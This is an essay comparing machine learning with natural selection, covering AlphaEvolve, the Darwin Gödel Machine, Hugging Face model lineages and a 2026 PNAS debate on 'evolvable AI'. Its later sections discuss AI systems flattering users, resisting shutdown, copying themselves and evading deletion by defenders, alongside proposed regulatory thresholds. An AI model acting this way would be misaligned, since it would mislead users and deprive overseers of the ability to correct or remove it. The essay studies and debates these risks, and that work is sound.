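The closest match between training and selection is in reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries behaviours and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The corresponding formula for populations is the replicator equation, which researchers use to study how strategies spread. In the notation of Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, with time measured continuously, it is:

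rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × [u(a) − ū]

Here π(a) is the share of the population that uses strategy a, u(a) is the payoff of that strategy, and ū is the average payoff. Strategies that do better than average spread in proportion to how common they already are. The equation also describes a single learner if π(a) is the probability that it chooses behaviour a. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population-policy equivalence, where a policy is a learner's set of probabilities.

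A learning rule called exponential weights, or Hedge, carries out the same process in steps. At each step, it multiplies every behaviour's probability by e^(step size × reward), where e is about 2.718. It then divides the results by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose one behaviour has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and another has a probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0. With a step size of 1, the first probability becomes 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272 and the second stays at 0.9. Dividing by their total, 1.172, gives the first behaviour a new probability of about 0.23. After five steps it is about 0.94. A strain that made up 10% of the bacteria in a flask would increase its share in exactly the same way if it multiplied 2.718-fold in each period while the other bacteria stayed constant in number.

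Some other learning rules behave in almost the same way. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) describes a simple one called cross learning, which follows the replicator equation more closely as its steps get smaller.

The common rule for training neural networks by reward, the policy gradient, does not quite match. It adjusts the scores that determine the probabilities, and multiplies each adjustment by the behaviour's current probability. In the example, the average reward is 0.1, so the rare behaviour's score rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 and the common one's falls by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The gap between the scores changes by 0.18 instead of 1, and the rare behaviour's probability rises only to about 0.12.

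Hennes and colleagues demonstrated this effect in matching pennies, a game in which a player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A learner using exponential weights switched to tails quickly. A policy-gradient learner had by then made tails so improbable that it was slow to switch, and it did even worse when the researchers added a third option that always lost. They fixed this by changing one line of the algorithm to remove the extra factor. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that using the natural gradient also gives the replicator equation exactly. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the numbers that produce them.

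Even an exact match with the replicator equation applies only to separate behaviours that someone could list. In that equation, a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero for ever. Unlike two strains of bacteria in a flask, the behaviours of a large model all depend on the same parameters, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of many others, including answers to questions that were not in its training.

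### Small mutations follow the slope

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, compared gradient descent with a simple kind of evolution that acts on a network's numbers. They began with one neural network and repeated these steps:

1. Add a small random amount to every number in the network.
2. Measure the error again.
3. Keep the mutant if its error is no higher, and otherwise go back to the parent.

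They proved that when the mutations are very small, this procedure amounts to gradient descent with random noise. Roughly half of all tiny random changes reduce the error slightly, and the procedure keeps those. The kept changes point in many directions, but each goes at least slightly downhill, so over many trials the sideways movements cancel out and the downhill movement remains. If σ is the typical size of the change to each number, the network moves downhill by an average of σ/√(2π) per trial. In a second version, the procedure sometimes also kept a slightly worse mutant, and the network's average movement then followed the simplest form of gradient descent.

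They tested the result on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 parameters, individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. With 7,489 parameters in eight hidden layers, the average of 100 runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent. With somewhat larger mutations, the networks still learned, but in a way that no longer matched gradient descent. With very large mutations, they did not learn in a reasonable time.

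This procedure only just counts as selection. Each trial creates a parent and a mutant, and only one of them has descendants. Whitelam and colleagues stress that the procedure needs no population larger than these two.

Their formula also helps explain why developers train large models with gradients. A mutation to N numbers covers a distance of about σ√N, but the average progress is only σ/√(2π), or about 0.4/√N of that distance. This fraction is 4% for a network of 90 numbers and less than a millionth for one of a trillion. A trillion-number model would need about 2.5 million tested mutations to get as far downhill as one gradient step the length of a single mutation.

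### What a shared formula proves

Frank, whose notation for the Price equation appears earlier, has since extended the comparison to most learning methods. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes every update in the form:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance, or how much better a variant does for each extra unit of the trait. In a population, the metric is the variance of the trait, or how widely the variants differ in it. The bias covers changes that don't come from the force and metric, such as the momentum that many training methods carry over from earlier steps, and the noise is random change.

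The three programs from the earlier table illustrate the first term. They scored 10, 20 and 30, and left 1, 1 and 2 copies. The variance of the scores is 66.7. Dividing each number of copies by the average gives 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5, and the best straight line through these values rises by 0.0375 for each point of score. Multiplying the variance by this slope gives 2.5, which is the selection part found before. In gradient descent, the change is the slope of performance multiplied by the step size, so the variance in a population plays the same role as the step size in training.

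Frank gets from selection to gradient descent by imagining a population whose members become more and more alike until they converge on a single point. The statistical slope then becomes the ordinary gradient. But the variance also shrinks to zero, and selection has no effect without variance. Frank therefore replaces the variance with a quantity from elsewhere, such as the engineer's step size. The mathematics is valid, but the result no longer has the population that made the process selection. Frank describes the law as a way of dividing up change, not as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

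Savings that earn compound interest and bacteria with plenty of food grow by the same formula. This doesn't make them the same kind of thing, but any result derived from the formula alone holds for both. Similarly, some facts about evolution apply to training because they depend only on the slopes and steps that the two processes share. For example, both can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, and noise can help both escape.

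Other facts about evolution depend on competition to leave copies, so they do not apply to a single model in training. Parasites appeared in Tierra because a program could get copied by exploiting its neighbours, but a model trained alone has no neighbours and gains nothing from being copied. Whitelam and colleagues also assumed a fixed measure of error, which natural selection lacks.

### Genetic algorithms

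Engineers have also used real selection for decades in genetic algorithms, which Boudry dates to the 1960s. An engineer starts with a population of candidate solutions, such as timetables or aerial designs, and a program scores each one. The program then makes new candidates from the best ones by random mutation and often by combining parts of two of them. It scores the new candidates and repeats the process.

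Such methods are mainly used on problems where a computer can test a solution but cannot compute a slope. Frank describes a popular one called CMA-ES, which tests a cloud of candidates around its current best guess and moves towards the better ones. In natural populations, strong selection uses up the variation it needs, as it would among the three copied programs, and mutation may take a long time to restore it. CMA-ES avoids this problem by keeping the cloud wide in directions that look promising.

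Selection can also act on individuals that learn. Frank gives a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which one string of 20 ones and zeros is right and every other string is equally bad. A random string has about a one in a million chance of being right, and selection cannot favor strings that are merely close. Hinton and Nowlan then let each individual try random changes during its life. Those born close to the answer found it more often and left more offspring, although they passed on only the string they were born with. Learning therefore allowed selection to favor strings that were close to the right one.

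Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues did something similar with neural networks. Each network inherited its starting numbers and its learning rate, then trained by gradient descent. Its final performance determined how many offspring it had, but it passed on only what it had inherited. In other methods, models also pass on their trained numbers, as when engineers copy a strong model over a weak one partway through training. Both approaches select among models, and gradient descent improves each model between rounds of selection.

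### AlphaEvolve

Random mutation is a poor way to improve a computer program, because most random changes break it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, gets its mutations from language models instead. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how a person first supplies a statement of the problem, a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scoring function. The scoring function is code that tests a candidate program and returns one or more numbers to maximise. The system then repeats these steps:

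1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with other past programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a written request for an improvement.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent, and the system applies them.
4. The scoring function tests the new program, often on easy cases first so that bad programs fail early.
5. The system stores promising programs with their scores, and keeps a variety of them as well as the best.

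Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49.

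That search began from a standard program that used gradient descent to look for multiplication methods. AlphaEvolve used selection to improve the program, rewriting how it started, how it measured its error and how it added noise.

Google also used the system on its own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered computing power that would otherwise have stood idle, an average of 0.7% of the total in Google's data centres. New code for one matrix operation ran 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 1%.

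Novikov and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed on two problems, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. In one test, they gave the language model the same starting program every time, so it could make many attempts but none could build on another. The results were much worse. They were also worse when the researchers used only a small language model or left out background information about the problem. Selection therefore needed both inheritance and good mutations.

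Comparing AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, gives some idea of how much the quality of the mutations matters. FunSearch used small language models and needed millions of proposals from them, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands. The amount of background information and other things had also changed, so the better models do not explain all of the difference.

People decide what counts as an improvement. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the scoring function as AlphaEvolve's fitness function, and the user normally writes it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided it to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that engineers who applied it to encryption on Google's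 chips also had to supply the instructions, the first program and the scoring code. AlphaEvolve is therefore a form of breeding in which the breeder chooses among unusually well-informed mutations.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that do other jobs, but in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the program that does the improving. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an imagined AI that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

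Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The language model never changes. Only the program around it does, including its tools and its way of working. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and so are agents with fewer offspring, but any agent can be chosen.
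2. The parent studies records of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had evolved better editing tools and had begun to try a task several times and choose among the attempts.

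Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row shows a setup close to inheritance without selection. Each agent changed its own code and passed on the new version, but test scores did not determine which agents had offspring. The score on SWE-bench rose by only 3 points. A bad change stayed in the lineage and made later improvements harder. The choice of parents therefore mattered a lot in this system.

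Choosing only the best agent also did worse than keeping the archive. In the full run on SWE-bench, two agents in the lineage that led to the final winner were worse than their parents, much as the successful lineage in Avida passed through a harmful mutation. Choosing only the best agent at each step might have ended that lineage.

The Polyglot scores show a risk of selecting on a small test. The winning agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks in the table but 30.7% of the full set, while the original agent scored 14% on both. Some of the winner's advantage on the 50 tasks was probably due to luck or a fit to that particular set.

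Boudry describes an argument by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that systems of this kind are "edging closer" to evolution without human control. He replies that people chose the benchmarks, so the process is still breeding. The design supports his view, because the agents could not change the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

### Newer systems

Researchers have since changed the parts that Zhang and colleagues held fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole lineage instead of its own score, so an agent that scores poorly but has strong descendants can remain a parent. Selection therefore acts on the ability to produce good offspring, whereas Zhang and colleagues only assumed that good coders would also be good at improving themselves.

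Hyperagents, another system from 2026, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that they made gains in several fields. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, without a generation of rivals, so its improvement looks more like learning within a lifetime.

Anyone can also run open versions of AlphaEvolve. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. With equal resources, it beat two other open systems on six of the nine. These methods are spreading beyond the companies that first built them, but users still supply the scores.

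### How much ability comes from each

Most of what present AI models can do comes from gradient training. It sets nearly all of the numbers inside them, and the searches described here depend on it for their mutations. Without a trained language model, AlphaEvolve would have to go back to random changes or handwritten mutation rules. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by about 1%, so Google would still have had Gemini without it.

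The Darwin Gödel Machine allows a rougher comparison on a single test, Polyglot. Eighty rounds of selection raised the score of an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. Replacing o3-mini in the original agent with another trained model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the score slightly more, to 32.0%, without any evolution. The evolved agent scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the evolved design added little once the model was better suited to the task.

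The result on SWE-bench was different. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The better model was of little use here until the program around it improved. The program and the model each increase the other's effect, so the credit can't be divided between them with a single percentage.

Judging from these cases, evolutionary search has so far contributed a little to the models themselves and more to some of the software that uses them. Its share could grow, because a search that finds one 1% saving can look for others, and each saving leaves more computing power for gradient training.

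## Whether successive AI models evolve by natural selection

Every search described so far ran inside one project, where a scoring program written by people determined which variants survived. In the wider population of AI models, companies release models, customers choose among them, and other developers modify the ones they can download, but nobody controls which models survive across the whole population. If that population evolves by natural selection, traits that nobody set out to produce could spread.

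### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument that this will happen, and will end badly, comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In outline:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems keep features of earlier ones.
3. Some systems spread more widely than others because of their features.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
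6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

The first half restates Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, and AI meets them easily. Armies, companies and private users need different things, so they will adapt AI systems in different ways. Even a new model whose training starts from random numbers inherits code, data and know-how from earlier work. More accurate or cheaper systems attract more users.

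Hendrycks also listed features that could help a system spread without helping its users. A system might only appear useful, for example by giving people the answers they hope for, or it might be hard to switch off. If turning off one AI system would halt a company's daily work and turning off another would not, the company will probably keep the first, even if the second is better.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Companies would face similar pressure. An AI agent instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so it may earn less and lose customers.

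This definition makes step 5 look stronger than it is. By definition, selection favours whatever spreads a variant's information, but whether that harms others depends on the environment. Friendly dogs leave more descendants than dogs that bite, because people feed them and let them breed. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that AI systems would spread better by harming people than by serving them.

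Hendrycks gives competition as the reason. He expects companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI, because rivals that do so will overtake those that don't. He thinks competition has already reduced people's control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Systems trained by gradient descent replaced such programs because they performed better, although even their makers understand them less well.

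Writers also disagree about whether copying by people is enough for evolution. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans until they can copy themselves completely without human help. Hendrycks holds that evolution does not require reproduction at all, only some similarity between one generation and the next. Evolution does seem to require something that leaves copies or descendants, but it can have help making them. Seedless bananas multiply only because growers plant cuttings, and a virus cannot copy itself without a living cell, yet selection acts on both.

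### Where AI falls on Godfrey-Smith's dimensions

Boudry and Friederich object that meeting Lewontin's conditions shows little, because populations can meet them to very different degrees. They use a scheme from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that places populations along several dimensions, with textbook cases of natural selection at one end and marginal cases at the other. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal because they copy themselves but do not mutate.

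| Dimension | Typical animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with rare errors | Perfect for duplicate files, low for successors that start from new random numbers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small in a lightly modified version, large when a company adopts a new design |
| Number of parents | One or two | One for most modified versions, many for a company's next model |
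| Effect of a small change | Usually small | Usually small for the numbers in a model, often large for the code that trains it |
| Success depends on the individual's own traits | Mostly | Partly, since a model can spread as the default in popular software |
| Separate line of reproduction | Eggs and sperm | The stored file from which people make copies |
| Foresight | None | Engineers predict the effects of changes and choose what to keep |

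AI closely resembles the textbook case on some of these dimensions but is far from it on others. Animals pass on their heredity only through eggs and sperm, so their offspring don't inherit changes to their muscles. Similarly, people copy a model from its stored file, so the copies usually lack what it picked up in conversations.

Natural selection needs some copying errors, or it runs out of variants. Cells like ours make at most about one error per ten billion letters of DNA copied. A computer copying a model's file normally makes none, so nearly all variation among AI models comes from people changing them on purpose.

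Those changes can be large. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, appeared in 2017 and soon displaced an earlier design, the recurrent network. Its inventors kept attention, a component that others had recently added to recurrent networks, and dropped the recurrent part, rather than working through hundreds of slightly altered recurrent networks.

A model can also spread for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Hendrycks, who treats the history of web browsers as a case of evolution, gives the example of Internet Explorer. Microsoft prevented users from removing it and required it for certain websites, so its popularity in those years was weak evidence that people preferred it.

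Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they try it, and they decide which versions survive. The process still counts as selection, but foresight affects which traits spread, and step 5 depends on that.

### Models with several parents

The number of parents matters because selection works best when a good lineage's advantages stay within that lineage. If companies copy one another's improvements, even those that lost customers soon have the same improvements, and the differences between lineages shrink. Bacteria also pass genes to neighbours that are not their offspring, but Boudry and Friederich expect much more of this kind of transfer among AI systems.

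A model's inheritance from several parents also depends on how developers combine them. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compared methods in simulations and trained networks. When a new model learned from the average of its parents' outputs, having several parents brought no benefit. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised the same problem against Darwin in 1867. If offspring were always an average of their parents, a useful new trait would halve in strength with every cross, and only about 3% of it would remain after five crosses. Genes avoid this because an offspring receives a gene whole or not at all. Similarly, when Gilestro combined specialised language models in a way that preserved each one's strongest contribution, the merged models outperformed all their parents.

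A line of models can also change through drift, because a model that learns from a limited sample of its parent's output will miss some rare items. In the simplest version of Gilestro's mathematics, the diversity left after *t* generations is

H = H₀(1 − 1/n)^t

Here *n* is the number of samples in each generation, H₀ is the starting diversity, and diversity means the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. With 200 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 138 generations.

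Adding real data can halt the loss of diversity. If developers add *m* real examples in each generation, and these are a small minority of the sample, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the sample is. Protecting a particular rare fact takes far more real data. If the fact occurs in one of every 10,000 real examples, developers need to add about 10,000 real examples per generation to have a good chance of including it.

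Trained networks lost diversity too, though not at exactly the predicted speed. One small image-generating network, trained repeatedly on its own output, went from producing thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. With about 10% real data, it kept all thirty. A new model may therefore lack an ability its predecessor had, even though nobody selected against that ability, so a difference between successive models is not in itself evidence of selection.

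### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected its records of 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Many records name the model a developer started from, so the researchers could draw family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. The deepest trees reached nearly 40 generations.

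The researchers treated each model's record, which lists its licence, languages, task and other details, as a rough equivalent of DNA. Related models had more similar records than unrelated ones, so these traits are heritable. But versions that developers had made from the same parent model resembled one another more than they resembled the parent.

Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with versions closer to their parent than to their siblings. Suppose a record has ten entries and each new version changes one of them at random. Each version differs from its parent in one entry, while two siblings usually differ in two. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if different developers tend to make the same changes.

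The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 links between parent and offspring models, mostly from more restrictive terms to freer ones, and some of these changes may have broken the original terms. The listed task changed in 23% of cases. Modified versions listed fewer languages, usually including English, and their documentation was about half as long.

In the Price equation, changes between parent and offspring count as transmission, which is separate from selection. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market and developers' habits caused these trends. They may be right, but the trends show what people change in the models they copy, not which models they choose to copy. To measure selection, researchers would have to compare models that have many offspring with models that have few.

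Models differ enormously in their number of offspring. The data contain about 191,000 links between a model and a version that someone trained further, and almost 120 million pairs of siblings, which works out to about 1,250 siblings for the average modified version. The average is this high because a few famous models produced most of the offspring. These differences could reflect selection, but also luck and the reputation of the company that made the model. The model with the most offspring was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, and the most downloaded was a program that detects sexually explicit images. Neither is a general problem-solver, so high fitness on this site does not require high intelligence.

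The data also include only the relationships that developers recorded, and they leave out closed models that companies run on their own computers. Software fills in some of the information automatically, which would make siblings look alike even if the models differed. Most importantly, Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models, not their abilities, so their results cannot show whether clever models have clever offspring, or more offspring than other models.

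### Experiments on AI architectures

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, looked for signs of evolution in performance instead. An architecture is a model's layout before training sets its numbers. Researchers often remove one part of a new architecture and measure how the score changes. Spiro gathered 935 such results from 161 papers, including some from smaller alterations, and treated each alteration as a mutation.

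Of the 568 experiments that removed a part completely, 68% lowered the score, 19% made little difference and 13% raised it. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1–6% of mutations are beneficial. The pattern was otherwise similar to that in fruit flies and yeast, with many small effects and a few very harmful ones. Spiro concludes that evolution has the same statistical structure in AI and in organisms, and that AI has more beneficial changes because people direct them.

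That explanation of the 13% is doubtful. If removing a part improves a model, the designers had included a part that made it worse. Researchers also usually run these experiments to show that each part is needed, not to improve the model. The percentage also depended on how Spiro collected the results. None of the 140 that he took from papers by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15% of the 795 that a language model extracted.

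The larger difficulty is that a benchmark score is not fitness, and the altered model in such an experiment usually leaves no copies. Any complicated machine would tend to get worse when someone removes its parts. Spiro acknowledges that deliberate changes to ordinary software also produce many small effects and a few large ones. He also had no raw data for most of the organisms, so he generated artificial data from published summaries for the comparison.

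Spiro also found that different research groups had independently invented 14 architectural features, such as attention, three to five times each. This resembles the repeated evolution of complex cognition in crows, apes and octopuses, but AI researchers read one another's papers, so their inventions are less independent than traits that evolved in separate animal lineages. The number of named architectures rose quickly after 2012 and then more slowly, as the number of species often does after a new group appears. But a count of new designs does not show that the better ones left more descendants.

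### Breeding and uncontrolled reproduction

Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection during his argument. Steps 1 to 4 use the minimal definition, which includes selective breeding, while Step 5 draws on evolution that nobody directed, as with the lions. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as lions do, but people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, and often kill those that bite.

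Whether selection is natural or artificial depends on whether people control reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates are no longer under human control, and the same would be true of AI systems that copied and spread themselves without human supervision. At present, people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4's successor came from such decisions, not from GPT-4 competing with other models.

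Breeding does not guarantee safety. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich deny only that selfishness will emerge by default when people do the selecting.

The line between breeding and uncontrolled reproduction is also not sharp. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that human control was only one of the relationships that produced domestic species, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic from wild populations. Most house cats, for example, choose their own mates. A program that automatically retrained and released AI models by rules people had written would fall somewhere between breeding and uncontrolled reproduction.

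Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeding. He argued that a company that breeds unselfish AI systems may lose business to a less careful rival, and that a system that turns out to be harmful is hard to remove once a business relies on it. He also argued that selecting against deception removes only the deception that testers notice.

Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well than they understand aircraft. They compare this limited understanding to that of breeders before genetics, when a new potato variety could unexpectedly turn out poisonous.

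They argue that an AI system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, and that natural selection could produce such deception only if each generation were slightly more deceptive than the last and developers never reacted effectively. This is right about deliberate scheming, but breeders can also miss a harmful trait that involves no motive to deceive, such as poison in a potato that looks edible. If users give higher ratings to flattering answers and developers keep the highest-rated models, the developers will breed flattery without wanting it. That supports the milder part of Hendrycks's argument, that competition can spread traits that harm users, but it is far from showing that AI systems will fight for their own survival.

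### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

On 20 April 2026, the US journal *PNAS* published an article on "evolvable AI" by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In their summary, carried in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they warn that ecosystem scenarios reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. So far they agree with Boudry and Friederich.

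They disagree about how safe breeding is. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that people have bred animals and plants for traits that do not affect human control over their reproduction. Breeding cows for more milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control other species because they have more of it. Each successful generation would therefore make the next harder to control.

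The three also doubted that there was a single breeder. When anyone can download, modify and share a model, many people with different aims influence which models spread. A company may select for obedience, but a website that uses its model may select for holding people's attention, and a criminal for avoiding detection.

Boudry used chess programs to answer the point about ability. After decades of improvement, they play far better than any person but have not become harder to control. He holds that a drive for self-preservation or dominance does not come with ability. Programmers would have to build it in, or thousands of generations of undirected selection would have to produce it.

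Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are concerned with whether an AI system could escape human control, while Boudry is concerned with whether it would be inclined to. A chess program has neither the ability nor the inclination. It understands nothing except chess, so getting better at the game gives it no means of deceiving its owner. A general model that writes software and persuades people would gain such means as it improved. Chess programs therefore show that a system can be highly skilled without being inclined to escape, but they don't show that people could easily control a highly skilled system that was so inclined.

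That inclination may also have other sources. Some AI researchers argue that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not reach the goal afterwards. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, describes this argument as resting on contested assumptions. Even if the argument is correct, it does not involve natural selection.

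Boudry replied that having many breeders was normal in the past. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without any plan, produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds. Their tastes differed, so dogs evolved in many directions. He expects the same variety to make it less likely that AI systems all become selfish.

That argument holds for traits on which breeders disagree. Dog owners wanted different sizes and coats, but nearly all wanted a dog that would not attack its owner, and most breeds became tamer than wolves. AI developers also disagree about many things, but almost all want more ability, the trait that worries Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. The Hugging Face data also show that thousands of separate developers can push the same traits in the same direction.

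*PNAS* later published a short letter from Boudry and an answer from the original group, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*. They made three main points about the risk:

- *Testing.* People can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.
- *Usefulness.* There is a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it, so breeders have a reason to accept less control.
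- *Precaution.* If the worst outcome is the collapse of society, governments should act before they are certain of the danger.

Müller and colleagues also point out that AI models have already copied themselves in tests. They do not attribute this to evolution, but they think it could lead to uncontrolled reproduction. Boudry had accepted that this will probably happen at some point, by accident or on purpose, so the two sides differ mainly over how soon it could happen and how much harm it would do.

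The argument from precaution does not settle either question. It supports cheap measures against an unlikely disaster, but taken literally it would justify almost any measure against any disaster an expert had described. The argument about testing is stronger because it applies to breeding itself. If one copy in a million behaves dangerously, a test of 10,000 copies has only about a 1% chance of including a dangerous one.

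Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, joined the exchange a week later. They found the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem useful but thought regulators could not enforce it, because nobody had specified when a system crosses from one to the other. They proposed checking five properties:

- whether the system can create new copies or instances of itself;
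- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether anything changes them, such as further training, merging or self-modification;
- whether rewards, sales, popularity or evasion affect which versions last;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through web browsers or rented computers.

They would also require developers of powerful agents to record each system's ancestry and to meet fixed conditions before release, including that a system may not obtain computers on its own and that developers can revoke each variant.

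This is a better approach than arguing over whether AI is "really" Darwinian. Models on Hugging Face already persist, vary and differ in how widely they spread, but people still make the copies, so independent copying would be the biggest change among the five properties. Rana and Singh call their conditions thresholds, but most are prohibitions with no number attached, and regulators would still have to decide how much of each property is too much. The record of licences on Hugging Face also suggests that voluntary rules would not survive many generations of modification.

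### Would uncontrolled reproduction favour intelligence?

Harm does not require intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which is extremely simple yet manipulates the behaviour of mammals. Selection for copying alone often favours whatever is quick to copy, as with the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes and the shrinking programs in Tierra.

Larger, more capable AI models need more computing power, so uncontrolled reproduction would favour intelligence only where it brought in enough extra resources. In an invented example, a small model needs one computer chip to run and a large model needs eight. If each copy of the small model gains control of half a chip a day, its population can grow by 50% a day. Each copy of the large model must gain four chips a day to grow as fast. It is unlikely to gain eight times as many chips as the small model where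 computers are poorly protected and any program can get in. It could do so if the chips were well guarded, or if it had to earn money to rent them. Small and large models could also coexist, as bacteria and animals do.

Attempts to remove such systems would add another kind of selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that any imperfect control favours the variants that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose there are 1,000 uncontrolled copies, one of which is hard to detect. In each round, defenders delete 90% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the hidden ones, and the survivors double. After four rounds only about 12 copies remain, but 10 or 11 of them are hidden. After 12 rounds there are more than 1,000 again, nearly all hidden.

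But defenders don't need to delete every hidden copy. If they could delete 60% of the copies in each round, the survivors would double to only 80% of the previous number, and the population would die out. People eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, but it is the only human disease they have eradicated, and a program can multiply much faster than a virus in a human population. Even if hidden copies survive, hiding is a narrow skill. Some computer viruses already alter their own code to avoid detection, and people don't generally consider them intelligent.

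Unlike viruses, AI systems that escaped human control would start with considerable abilities that their developers had given them. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more inclined to lick people than to bite them. AI systems might likewise keep some of their trained helpfulness, at least for a while. They might also keep their intelligence for a while after it stopped being useful.

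Selection could later remove that intelligence, as it removed the nervous systems of some parasites, but only if smaller variants appeared. Exact copying would not produce them, so a person or the AI system itself would have to compress the model. Boudry and Friederich argue that systems able to redesign themselves would probably direct their own evolution. If so, the important question would be what those systems would choose to change, rather than what natural selection favours.

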